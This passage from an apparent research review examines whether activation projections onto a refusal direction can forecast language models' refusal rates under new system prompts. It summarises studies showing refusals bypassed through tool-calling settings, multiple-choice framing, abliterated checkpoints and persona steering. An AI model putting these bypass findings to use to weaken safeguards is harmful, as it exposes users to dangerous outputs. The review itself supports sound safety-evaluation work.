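Several studies have run similar tests with other changes to a prompt. The strongest evidence for mediation comes from Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They inserted a single irrelevant word associated with harm, such as "bomb", into requests, which raised refusals in all eight models they tested. They computed a direction from the average difference between activations with a harm word and with a neutral word of similar length. They then subtracted 1.5 times the average shift at the last two tokens before the response, which removed 41% to 92% of the added refusals, depending on the model. Adding the same amount to requests without the word raised refusals by 4 to 39 percentage points, while random shifts of equal length changed them by at most 2 points.

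These percentages somewhat overstate the projection's effect, since the researchers subtracted more than the average shift. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-4B, subtracting half the average shift from requests with harm words lowered refusals by 8.0 points, and adding it to requests with neutral words raised them by 8.6. Zhang and colleagues also had an advantage, because they built their direction from the same kind of change whose effect they wanted to explain. It may be worth building a direction for system prompts in a similar way, from the average difference between activations under strict and permissive prompts, as long as it is tested on new prompts.

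Mediation was weaker when the change was the presence of tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models harmful requests as ordinary chat messages and as tasks for which they could call tools, such as one that places a trade. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests that it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool setting. The average projection was lower with tools in four of the five models, and a low projection predicted unsafe calls in all five. The researchers then set each request's projection back to its value in chat:

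| Model | AUROC for predicting unsafe calls | Unsafe calls that became safe or disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.81 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 20% |
| Command-R-7B | 0.77 | 34% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.79 | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.86 | 13% |

The projection predicted refusals best in Llama, but mediation was weakest there, and tools did not significantly lower Llama's average projection. A projection can therefore rank requests well within one setting even when it explains little of the difference between settings. A forecast has to predict that difference when the system prompt changes.

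When the intervention prevented an unsafe call, the model usually made no call rather than a safer one. The low percentages may partly reflect poor choices of direction. Gupta and colleagues chose the layer with the largest gap between harmful and benign requests, which was late in the network in every model. Only Command-R's direction met Arditi and colleagues' limit on side effects, and ablating the direction in Qwen and Gemma raised refusals instead of lowering them. System prompts with added safety rules also reduced unsafe calls on requests that the models had refused in chat, for instance from 25% to 3% in Gemma. The researchers did not test whether a change in the projection caused this reduction.

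A prompt can also bypass refusal by starting a process that competes with it. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, compared open questions about hazardous topics with multiple-choice versions of them. Llama-3.1-8B often refused the open versions but almost never the multiple-choice ones. For questions it usually refused, the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction was about 0.11 in the open version and 0.036 in the multiple-choice version, close to the 0.03 for benign prompts. The instruction to answer with a letter made refusal less likely whether it was in the system prompt or the user's message.

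The lower similarity could be the reason Llama stopped refusing, or it could be a by-product of the model choosing an answer letter. To test the second possibility, the researchers disabled ten attention heads that promote the answer letters. The probability of the token that usually opens a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. So choosing a letter suppresses refusal to some extent, although the model still usually chose the correct letter with the ten heads disabled. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

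### Forecasting with partial mediation

The projection can forecast refusals even if it doesn't mediate the whole effect of system prompts on them. If the prompts' other effects on refusals rise and fall with their effect on the projection, a curve fitted to known prompts will include both. The curve will fail for a new prompt that combines the two in different proportions.

For example, suppose each unit of projection adds 0.5 to the log-odds of refusal, and the prompts used to fit the curve add another 0.5 per unit in other ways, so the curve has a slope of 1. If a new prompt raises the projection by 2 units and has no other effect, and the model refuses 20% of requests without it, the curve predicts a refusal rate of 65%, but the true rate is 40%. The curve can also predict too few refusals. A prompt could leave the projection unchanged but greatly increase refusals by the same route as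 Llama 2's default prompt when the direction is removed, and the curve would predict no change.

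## How can a projection be turned into a predicted refusal rate?

To convert projections into refusal rates, a forecaster needs a curve fitted to system prompts for which both are known.

### The procedure

1. Fix a set of requests, for example 100 clearly harmful, 100 borderline and 100 clearly harmless ones.
2. Collect varied system prompts for calibration, and include the case of no system prompt.
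3. Run every request under every one of these prompts. Record the projection from the forward pass, then sample several responses and have a judge label each one.
4. Fit a curve that gives the chance of refusal at each projection.
5. Under a new system prompt, run only the forward passes. Use the curve to convert each request's projection into a chance of refusal, and average these chances separately for harmful, borderline and harmless requests.
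6. Test the method by leaving whole system prompts out of step 4 and comparing the predictions for them with the observed rates.

The borderline requests are included mainly to help fit the curve, because requests that the model always or never refuses provide little information about how steep the curve is.

The labels in step 3 should come from full responses. The probability that a response opens with a stock refusal takes less compute to measure, but it is less reliable, and a curve fitted to it would predict the opening words better than it predicts refusals. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the probability of "I can't" in Llama-3.2-3B. About 88% of the refusals in a set of 11,000 labelled responses opened this way, but the probability separated refusals from answers with an AUROC of only 0.764.

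The closest existing version of this procedure compares checkpoints instead of system prompts. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, take refusal directions from a model family's official release and measure how strongly other versions of the model align with them on 11 harmful requests and 11 jailbreak prompts. They scale the drop in alignment using versions whose rates of harmful compliance they already know, and convert it to a score from 0 to 100:

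score = 100 / (1 + exp[5 × (scaled drop − 0.75)])

After calibration, scoring each new version requires only forward passes. However, 5 and 0.75 are fixed settings that were not fitted to refusals. The official release has a drop of zero by definition, so it scores 97.7, even though Gemma's official release complied with 23% of harmful requests in the researchers' own test. Huang and colleagues therefore warn against reading the score as a probability of safety. Predicting a refusal rate requires fitting the curve's position and steepness to observed refusals.

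### Which layer and which token

A direction exists at every layer, and the usual ways of choosing a layer can all pick a bad one. In their study of tool use, Gupta and colleagues chose the layer with the largest gap between harmful and benign requests. This rule favors late layers because each layer adds to the activations, so they tend to grow with depth. In all five models, it picked a layer 81% to 84% of the way through, near the end of the range they searched. The chosen layers in Qwen and Llama did not meet the limit on side effects, although 4 of the 21 layers searched in Qwen and 11 of the 41 in Llama would have met it.

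In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead trained a classifier at each layer to separate refused from answered requests and kept the layer with the highest AUROC. This method uses better labels, but it can still select a direction that has little effect on refusal. In Qwen3-8B, steering along the chosen direction by one standard deviation raised refusals of benign requests from 6.25% to 8.85%, and so did steering along a random direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same steering raised refusals from 17% to 24%, while a random direction slightly lowered them.

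Steering tends to work best near the middle of the network. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) found that steering at a poorly chosen layer had no effect or produced nonsense, and that the best layers were near the midpoint. In persona experiments, Bigelow and colleagues found one most effective layer per model: layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, 14 in Qwen2.5-7B and 20 in Gemma-2-9B. But Chang and colleagues' comparison of training runs showed that the best layer for steering may not be the best for measuring.

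Choosing the layer and token that best predict refusal rates under the calibration prompts risks overfitting. Suppose there are 160 combinations of layer and token, all independent and none related to refusal. With 20 system prompts, the best combination would typically have a correlation of about 0.6 with refusal rates, positive or negative, by chance. The effect would be smaller in a real model because neighboring layers resemble each other, but for each prompt left out, the forecaster should still choose the layer and token again using only the other prompts. Averaging over a block of layers, as Huang and colleagues do with layers 22 to 30 of Llama, reduces the number of choices.

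The default is to read the projection at the last template token, but Epifantsev and colleagues did so only in Qwen3-8B and used the fifth token from the end in Llama-3.1-8B. Either position works for a forecast as long as it falls on the same template token under every system prompt, which requires counting from the end of the input.

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) predicted traits such as empathy and toxicity in a custom chatbot by projecting the activation at the final token of the system prompt itself. This takes one forward pass per prompt, but the activation can't reflect a request that comes later, so it can't give separate forecasts for harmful and harmless requests. Shorter prompts also had larger scores than longer ones with equivalent content, and the scores were reliable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. A forecaster who measures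 at a template marker after the request avoids comparing different final tokens, but should still check whether errors grow with the length of the system prompt.

### Dot product or cosine similarity

A projection equals the activation's length times its cosine similarity with the direction. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) points out that comparisons of average projections therefore depend on activation length, which cosine similarity divides out.

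The dot product and cosine similarity can lead to different predictions for the same prompt. In the earlier worked example, prompt B changed an activation from (2, 2, 0) to (3, −2, 1) and left the projection at 2. The activation became longer, from 2.83 to 3.74, so its cosine similarity fell from 0.71 to 0.53. A forecast based on the dot product would predict no change in refusals, and one based on cosine similarity would predict fewer.

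Some evidence favors cosine similarity. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models. Classifiers given only the direction of each activation did about as well as those given the full activation, while classifiers given only its length performed close to chance. They didn't test refusal. The choice between cosine similarity and the dot product probably matters little in Llama and Qwen models, where last-token activations had similar lengths in the middle and later layers, and more in Gemma, where the lengths varied widely. However, steering adds a fixed amount to the dot product but not to the cosine similarity, so the dot product fits more naturally with a curve based on steering experiments.

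A few extreme entries can distort either measure. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports entries up to 100,000 times larger than others, with values that hardly depend on the input. If the activations in the worked example had a fourth entry of 1,000, unrelated to refusal, the cosine similarities of 0.71 and 0.81 would shrink to 0.002 and 0.005. The dot product would stay reliable only if the direction's weight on that entry were almost exactly zero. With a weight of 0.1, a 1% fluctuation in the entry would move the projection by 1.

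To handle these extreme values, *Risk and Refusal* masks the five entries with the largest average size at each layer, both when computing the direction and when projecting onto it. This takes little compute but may be unnecessary at the last token, because Sun and colleagues found the extreme values in Llama 2 7B only at the first token of the input and at the first period or line break.

### The scale and its zero

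Raw projections are on different scales in different models. Gupta and colleagues report that the average gap between harmful and benign requests was about 7 in Mistral-7B and 18,500 in Gemma-3-27B. To put models on one scale, Miao and colleagues divide each projection by the standard deviation of projections for ordinary requests. This makes shifts easier to compare, but the same shift can still have different effects in two models, so each model needs its own curve.

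The standard deviation should come from one fixed condition, such as no system prompt. If the forecaster standardized the projections separately under each system prompt, subtracting that prompt's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the average projection would be zero under every prompt, and the shift meant to predict refusals would disappear.

A projection of zero also doesn't necessarily mean no tendency to refuse, because activations aren't scattered evenly around the origin. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) found that the average cosine similarity between pairs of activations was above zero in GPT-2, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Llama 2, though much lower in Llama 2 than in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. Activations therefore share an offset that is unrelated to the request.

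Marshall and colleagues correct for the offset by measuring from a reference point. Let r be the difference-in-means vector before scaling to unit length, and v₀ the average activation for harmless requests. The position of an activation v is then

s = r · (v − v₀) / (r · r)

The quantity s is an affine function of the activation (a linear function plus a constant). It is 0 at the harmless average and 1 at the harmful average. In the worked example, those averages had projections of 2.33 and 5.33, so s = (projection − 2.33) / 3. The request's projection of 2 gives s = −0.11. Prompt A raises the projection to 5, which gives s = 0.89.

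The reference point, where the projection counts as zero, matters most when intervening on a model's activations. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model, setting the projection to zero produced gibberish, while setting it to its average on harmless prompts produced a coherent answer to a harmful request. The reference point matters less for forecasting, because a fitted curve with an intercept makes the same predictions whichever one is used. It still affects curves fitted without an intercept, percentage changes in the raw projection, and cosine similarity, because moving the origin changes the angles that cosine similarity measures.

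"Affine" describes how s depends on the activation, not how refusals depend on s, so s values of 0 and 1 don't correspond to refusal rates of 0% and 100%. When Marshall and colleagues set s directly in Llama 3 8B, it came closest to fully determining refusal at −0.5 and 1.5. Nearer the middle of that range, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests were further apart, even with the same s. The curve may therefore need separate intercepts for harmful and harmless requests.

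### From log-odds to a curve

A straight line is a poor way to link s to the chance of refusal p, because it eventually predicts chances below 0% or above 100%. Log-odds have no such limits, so the simplest workable assumption is that they follow a straight line:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·s

Exponentiating both sides gives p / (1 − p) = exp(a + b·s), and solving for p gives the logistic, or sigmoid, curve:

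p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(a + b·s)])

The intercept a sets the chance of refusal at s = 0, and the slope b sets how much each unit of s adds to the log-odds. With a = −1 and b = 2, the curve gives:

| s | Log-odds | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% |

On this curve, prompt A would raise the chance of refusing the request in the worked example from 23% to 69%.

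There is also a reason to expect a straight line in log-odds. Suppose that the values of s for refused requests follow a normal distribution with mean m₁, those for answered requests follow one with mean m₀, and both have standard deviation σ. If half of all requests end in refusal, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds of refusal at s = [(m₁ − m₀) / σ²] × [s − (m₁ + m₀) / 2]

With means of 0.75 for refused requests and 0.25 for answered ones, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for both, the log-odds of refusal are exactly −1 + 2s. A different overall share of refusals changes only the intercept. If refused requests are more spread out than answered ones, the log-odds also include an s² term and are no longer linear in s.

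The bell-curve threshold model used earlier for d′ and c gives almost the same S shape as the logistic curve. With suitable scaling, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point. The difference matters only for rare outcomes. Three standard deviations below the midpoint, the bell-curve model gives 0.13% and the matching logistic curve gives 0.6%. For a model that complies with about 1% of harmful requests, the choice of curve could change the predicted compliance rate severalfold, and only a large number of sampled responses could show which curve is right.

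### Converting each request before averaging

The curve applies to individual requests, so the predicted refusal rate is found by converting each projection to a chance of refusal and then averaging those chances. For example, two requests with s = 0 and s = 3 have chances of 27% and 99% on the curve above, which average to 63%. Averaging the projections first gives s = 1.5, which the curve converts to 88%. This is too high because the curve flattens near the top, so moving a request from 1.5 to 3 adds only 11 percentage points to its chance of refusal, while moving one from 1.5 to 0 removes 61.

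For harmless requests, the error usually goes the other way. If 90 requests have s = −1 and 10 have s = 1, the expected refusal rate is 12%, but converting their average position of −0.8 gives only 7%. Averaging first gives too low a rate here because most over-refusals come from the few harmless requests that look dangerous.

The same rule applies to fitting the curve. A curve fitted to each prompt's average projection and overall refusal rate will generally be flatter than the curve for single requests, so it would give wrong predictions for single requests.

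### Separating requests from prompts

A curve fitted to all requests and prompts together can also mislead, because most of the variation in s will usually come from the requests. A request for a recipe and a request for bomb instructions differ more in s than the same request does under two system prompts. The fitted slope will then mostly describe how refusals differ between requests, but the forecast depends on how refusals change when only the prompt changes, and that slope may be different. In the tool experiments, for example, the projection predicted unsafe calls best in Llama-3.1-70B, yet restoring the projection to its value in chat prevented a smaller share of unsafe calls in that model than in the others.

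A better formula starts from each request's observed behavior with no system prompt:

log-odds under the new prompt = log-odds with no prompt + b × (change in s)

If the model refuses a request 5% of the time with no system prompt, and the new prompt raises s by 1, a slope of 2 changes the log-odds from −2.94 to −0.94 and the chance of refusal to 28%. This method estimates the slope only from changes between prompts, but it needs a baseline refusal rate for each request, and a request with no refusals in 20 samples has log-odds of minus infinity. A common fix is to add half a refusal and half an answer to the counts, which gives 0.5 out of 21, or 2.4%. The forecast for such a request depends heavily on this correction.

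### Evidence for the curve

The best evidence that separate effects add in log-odds is the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, a·m + b + γN^(1−α), where m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples in the prompt.

They derive the sum from Bayes' rule, in which the odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal its prior odds times the strength of the evidence. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. They treat steering as a change in the model's prior odds of behaving like a given persona, and each example as evidence for that persona. The power 1 − α makes later examples count for less than earlier ones.

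For each persona and model, the researchers tested 29 steering strengths with 25 numbers of examples. They averaged the results over 100 sequences of examples and fitted the four constants to the resulting 725 averages. To test the formula, they repeatedly left out two or three neighboring steering strengths and predicted the results for them. The correlation between predictions and results was 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. It was 0.96 on a task where the model had to learn scrambled sentiment labels for financial news, and 0.87 for personas that the model already tended to match.

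None of these numbers is a refusal rate under a system prompt. The persona experiments measured the probability that the model would answer "Yes" or "No" to a question such as whether it would make a certain statement. The test was also easier than forecasting in two ways. The omitted steering strengths mostly lay between strengths used in the fit, whereas a new system prompt is a new kind of input. The researchers also set the strength m themselves, while a forecaster has to measure a shift that may be only part of what the prompt does. The formula uses the number of examples, not how far they moved the activations. The result supports the shape of the curve and the idea that separate influences add in log-odds, but it doesn't show how accurate a refusal forecast would be.

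### Sudden changes near the threshold

On a logistic curve, a small shift in s changes the chance of refusal, p, by about b × p × (1 − p) times the size of the shift. The effect is largest at p = 50% and close to zero when p is near 0% or 100%. Suppose a model has a steep curve, with log-odds of refusal equal to −5 + 10s. Raising s from 0 to 0.2 increases the chance of refusal from 0.7% to 5%, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the chance from 27% to 73%.

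Two influences that add in log-odds can therefore produce a sudden change together when neither does much alone. In the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, the persona becomes more likely than not once the sum passes zero. If the log-odds were m − 4 + √N, where m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples, the sum would reach zero at 16 examples without steering, 9 with a steering strength of 1 and 25 with a strength of −1. The fitted formula's predictions of this number correlated with the actual number at 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.91 in Qwen2.5-7B.

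A system prompt edit that seemed harmless in one product could therefore change many refusals in another, if the second product's longer prompt had already brought requests close to the threshold. The overall refusal rate changes gradually when the requests' projections are far apart, because they cross the threshold one by one, and abruptly when many are close together.

Forecasts are also least certain, in percentage points, near the threshold. An error of up to 0.5 in the log-odds can move a 50% forecast to anywhere from 38% to 62%, but a 3% forecast only to between 1.8% and 4.9%. The relative error is larger at 3%, which matters if the forecast is for the rate of harmful compliance.

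### Why the number of system prompts sets the limit

If a forecaster has only 10 system prompts, adding more requests under each one soon stops improving the curve. Each system prompt probably affects refusals in some way that the projection misses, and this effect is common to all the requests under that prompt. Sampling more requests therefore measures the effect more precisely but doesn't average it out.

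A simple model shows how much this matters. Let τ be the standard deviation of these prompt-specific effects in log-odds, and σ the standard deviation of the remaining noise for each request. With S system prompts and Q requests under each, the standard error of the curve's height near the middle of the data is about

√(τ²/S + σ²/(S × Q))

With τ = 0.5 and σ = 2, the results are:

| System prompts | Requests per prompt | Standard error (log-odds) |
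|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.05 |

Increasing the number of prompts tenfold cuts the error by more than two thirds, whereas doing the same for requests hardly reduces it. Even if we knew the curve perfectly, the prediction for a new prompt would still miss that prompt's own effect, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 and is unknown because nobody has sampled responses under that prompt.

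The value of τ here is illustrative, but prompt-specific effects can be large. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) fitted a logistic regression to false refusals under prompts that named a sociodemographic persona. Compared with the reference persona, naming a Black persona added 2.62 to the log-odds of refusal and naming a man added 0.06. An increase of 2.62 would raise a 5% refusal rate to 42%. The study didn't measure projections, so they might capture some or all of this effect, but a calibration set without personas couldn't show whether they do.

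Paraphrases had a weaker effect than personas in that regression, which suggests that ten wordings of one instruction are much less useful than ten different instructions. Paraphrases still help to check whether equal refusal rates come with equal shifts. Zheng and colleagues' 16,000 responses per model count as only four conditions for this purpose: three safety prompts, two of which share text, and no prompt.

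The test in step 6 has to use the same grouping. If a forecaster sets aside random responses, the curve will already have been fitted to other responses under the same system prompt, and the test will measure how well it interpolates. Leaving out a whole prompt is a fairer test, and leaving out a whole family of similar prompts is fairer still. Confidence intervals should also treat each group as one unit. Gupta and colleagues do this for their tool experiments by resampling whole groups of related prompts, 128 in all. With few units, the intervals can be very wide. Huang and colleagues had only six test models per family, and their 95% interval for the rank correlation in Gemma ran from 0.00 to 1.00.

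The calibration prompts also need to cover a wide range of shifts. If they all move s by about the same amount, they determine one point on the curve but not its slope. The logistic shape is only a guess beyond the range they cover. In the persona experiments, very strong steering pushed the probability of a matching answer back toward 50%, whereas a logistic curve would predict nearly 0% or 100%. If a new prompt moves many requests beyond the calibrated range, the forecaster should sample responses under it and add that prompt to the calibration set.

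## How accurate have predictions from activations been?

Researchers have used activations to make three kinds of prediction, and success at one is weak evidence for the others. Some studies predict how a model will respond to individual requests, with the model and system prompt held fixed. Others rank checkpoints, which have different weights, on the same requests. The third kind predicts the effect of a new system prompt, with the weights and requests held fixed. Most published results are of the first two kinds.

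### Predicting single requests

Activations recorded before a response begins contain information about what the response will be. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) trained linear probes (simple linear predictors) on the activations of reasoning models to estimate the probability of later behaviors. The probes did much better than always guessing the average, but that baseline is easy to beat because a probe could do so just by recognizing the topic.

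In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) used Qwen3.5-9B's activations on a request to predict its average activation over the answer it had yet to write. They trained the predictors on 500,000 requests with four sampled answers each. They then took classifiers that detect behaviors such as deception in real answers and applied them to the predicted activations. In all four groups of behavior, their best predictor did better on new requests than a classifier that used only the request's activations, though some of the gains were small.

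Two of their other results matter more for refusal forecasts. A linear predictor did better than the neural networks with less training data, but they overtook it as the number of requests grew. A linear method is probably also the better starting point for someone with a few dozen system prompts. Activations from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, also predicted the answer activations of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 almost as well as those models' own activations did. This suggests that much of what makes the answer predictable comes from the request rather than from how a particular model processes it. Predictability that comes from the request doesn't help forecast the effect of a new system prompt, because the requests are the same before and after the change.

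A probe may also add little to what the words of a request already reveal. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests (not refusals) on XSTest, where safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a text-only classifier's. On a second collection the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful. The equivalent check for system prompts would compare the projection with a forecast made from the prompt's text alone.

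Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe trained on a base model still works on models later trained from it. In these successors, the direction from safe to unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the unchanged probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The models that Chang and colleagues trained separately had directions nearly at right angles to each other, so a shared starting point evidently matters a lot. However, AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks requests. If a successor's scores all rose by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same, but a curve fitted to the base model would predict the wrong refusal rates.

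### Ranking checkpoints

Some fine-tuned or merged versions of open-weight models refuse much less than the originals. Huang and colleagues designed the RAS score to find those versions without generating responses. The score relies on related models sharing a refusal direction, which Tsatsos's results make plausible.

The researchers studied the Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B families. RAS depends on how far a model's average cosine similarity with the official release's refusal directions has dropped, with direct harmful requests and jailbreak prompts each counting for half. Each family had five to seven calibration models with known rates of harmful compliance. A scaled drop of 1 equals the median drop among the calibration models that complied with at least 80% of harmful requests. The researchers then adjusted the scaled drop for how quickly compliance rises with the drop in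 each family.

For example, the researchers altered the official Llama model in steps to weaken its refusals. After eight steps, its combined alignment had fallen from 0.238 to −0.116, a drop of 0.354. Dividing this drop by Llama's scale of 0.378 and multiplying by its adjustment of 0.971 gives 0.910, which the RAS formula converts to a score of 31. The altered model complied with 82% of harmful requests.

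The main test used 18 models, six from each family, that were not used in the calibration. The researchers compared each model's score with the share of harmful requests it did not comply with, according to a judge model. In the table, the Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation compares only their rank order. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

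| Family | Pearson | Spearman | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.926 (0.46–0.99) | 0.943 (0.52–1.00) | 14 of 15 |
| Gemma | 0.994 (0.94–1.00) | 0.771 (0.00–1.00) | 12 of 15 |
| Qwen | 0.952 (0.62–0.99) | 0.943 (0.52–1.00) | 14 of 15 |
| All 18 models | 0.934 (0.83–0.98) | 0.851 (0.64–0.94) | 127 of 153 (83.0%) |

The choice of models made these strong correlations easier to achieve. Six of the 18 models have "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, and abliteration deliberately weakens the same refusal representations that RAS measures. A few models with very low scores and very high compliance can produce a high correlation on their own. Suppose eight of the 18 had lost most of their refusals and the other ten had not. A score that separated the two groups perfectly but ordered the models within each group at random would still put 76% of pairs in the right order,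 on average. The Gemma results could reflect this kind of clustering, since they fall almost perfectly on a straight line but three of the 15 pairs are in the wrong order. With only six models per family, the intervals are too wide to show how well RAS ranks similar models.

The individual misses are more informative. Lexi-Uncensored-V2, one of the Llama calibration models, had an alignment of 0.064 on direct harmful requests and a harmful-compliance rate of 93.9%. The official Llama model had almost the same alignment after four of the weakening steps, but complied with less than half as many requests:

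| | Alignment, direct requests | Alignment, jailbreak prompts | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexi-Uncensored-V2 | 0.064 | −0.057 | 93.9% |
| Official Llama, weakened in four steps | 0.051 | −0.047 | 44.8% |

The formula gives Lexi a score of about 68 out of 100. Using only 11 requests can't explain this score, because the official Llama model's average alignment varied little across different sets of 11 direct harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 0.018. Most of the reduction in Lexi's refusals seems to come from a change that the projection doesn't capture. A curve fitted to the weakened Llama models, whose compliance rose steadily as their alignment fell, would have badly underestimated Lexi's compliance. A refusal forecast could fail in the same way if a new system prompt worked differently from the calibration prompts.

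Other predictions were wrong in different ways. A Gemma version trained on another model's reasoning had lower alignment than the official release on direct requests (−0.026 against 0.037), yet it complied with fewer harmful requests (7.6% against 23.0%). Among the 18 test models, Aion-RP-Llama-3.1-8B scored much higher than its behavior justified. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two sets of prompts may have differed too much, or that refusals may have changed during generation, but they couldn't identify the cause.

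The scores also depend on the fixed settings in the formula. Moving the midpoint from 0.75 to values between 0.40 and 1.10 changed scores by up to about 20 points on average, but did not change how the models ranked. RAS is therefore better suited to deciding which checkpoints to test first than to estimating a compliance rate.

The researchers measured these runtimes, in seconds, on one H100 GPU. The RAS times include setup:

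| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAS, one model | 545 | 227 | 339 |
| Behavioral test, one model | 572 | 6,310 | 2,025 |
| RAS, five models | 907 | 392 | 561 |
| Behavioral test, five models | 2,862 | 31,548 | 10,126 |

For five models, RAS was 3.2 times as fast as the behavioral test in Llama and 80.5 times as fast in Gemma. The speedups differ mainly because the behavioral test took 11 times as long for a Gemma model as for a Llama model. The RAS times exclude choosing the layers by hand and measuring compliance in the official and calibration models. If each compliance measurement took as long as one behavioral test, RAS would start to save time overall at the 11th Llama model, or the seventh Gemma or Qwen model.

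### Predicting what a system prompt asks for

No published study appears to have fitted a curve to some system prompts and then predicted refusal rates under others. The closest studies either predict something other than refusal or don't measure behavior.

*Neural Transparency*, by Karny and colleagues, is about system prompts but doesn't compare its predictions with behavior. The researchers computed directions for eight traits in Llama-3.2-3B. For each trait, another language model wrote five pairs of opposing system prompts, such as one asking for compassion and one asking for detachment. Llama answered 40 questions under each prompt, and a judge model removed responses that didn't show the intended trait. The direction was the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of responses.

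To test a direction, they had a language model write 25 new system prompts for the trait, five at each level from 1 to 5. They projected the activation at each prompt's final token onto the direction and calculated R², the share of the variation in projections that the requested level explained:

| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73–0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56–0.57 |
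| Hallucination | 0.34 |

The activations were used to predict the level that each prompt was written to express, and nobody checked how the chatbot behaved under those 25 prompts. The results show that the activations reflect what a prompt asks for, which a person could also learn by reading it. A forecast is valuable when a model doesn't do what its prompt asks. The R² values may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the layer with the best average R² on the same prompts. Prompt length also affected the scores.

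This gap affects how to interpret their user study, in which 80 people each designed a chatbot for emotional support. The participants' expectations differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits, and Karny and colleagues concluded that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave. But the scores could be wrong instead, and checking that would require measuring the chatbots' behavior. Participants who saw the scores also reported more trust in their chatbot than those who didn't (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7), but were no more confident that they could predict unintended behavior. Seeing the scores evidently raised trust before anyone had shown that the scores were accurate.

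### Personas and harmful answers

*The Assistant Axis* compares projections with harmful answers. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play hundreds of characters and computed the average activation for each. The axis runs from the characters' overall average to the model's default assistant, so a low projection means the model has moved away from its usual persona.

They then combined system prompts for 275 roles with 10 unrelated questions and projected the model's 2,750 first answers onto the axis. After each answer, they asked one harmful question, repeating this with 440 different harmful questions. The correlation between the first answer's projection and the rate of harmful answers had an absolute value of 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model. A straight-line fit to the projections would therefore explain only 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate (the square of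 the correlation).

Distance from the assistant persona shows that behavior might change, but not in which direction. In one example, angels and demons are about equally far from the persona, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers. The axis worked better as a one-sided test, since the model very rarely gave harmful answers when its activations projected near the assistant end.

Two features of the study limit its use for forecasting refusals. First, the researchers computed the projection from the tokens of the model's initial answer, whereas a refusal forecast would use only the input. Second, when they steered models toward the assistant end of the axis during persona-based jailbreaks, harmful answers fell considerably, but refusals rose only slightly in some models. The models usually engaged with the question and redirected it toward something harmless. A prompt with this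 effect could make a model much safer while barely changing its refusal rate.

Predicting a persona's effect from its traits would avoid running the actual system prompt, but *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can fail. Of the traits tested in Llama-3.1-8B, conscientiousness had the direction that pointed most strongly away from the refusal direction. Steering the model toward a conscientious and agreeable persona made 81.8% of its responses to harmful requests unsafe. With a system prompt describing the same persona, matched for how strongly the model expressed it, only 3.8% were unsafe. The two methods also produced quite different activations, with cosine similarities of 0.11 to 0.20 at the layers the researchers considered critical for safety. A forecast should therefore use the activation shift that the prompt's own text produces.

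The same study suggests a baseline that needs no activations. Li and colleagues ranked 25 persona prompts by how many unsafe responses they produced in each of four models, and the rankings correlated with each other at 0.71 to 0.96. Testing prompts on one model can therefore give a good idea of which will be most dangerous in another, but not of how often they will produce unsafe responses. A persona based on psychopathy produced them 27.6% of the time in Llama and 53.3% in Gemma-3-27B.

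### The closest test on whole system prompts

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the test that a refusal forecast needs. It compares activations taken only from the input with behavior measured under whole system prompts. However, the behavior was not refusal, and the models were unusual.

Researchers fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on bad advice about subjects such as medicine and finance. Every training example included a system prompt that told the model it was malicious and evil. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to stop the bad behavior from spreading to ordinary conversations. It largely worked in the 7B model, which gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt. The rate was 48.1% with the malicious prompt, and some milder prompts, such as one asking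 for unusual tips, also brought the behavior back.

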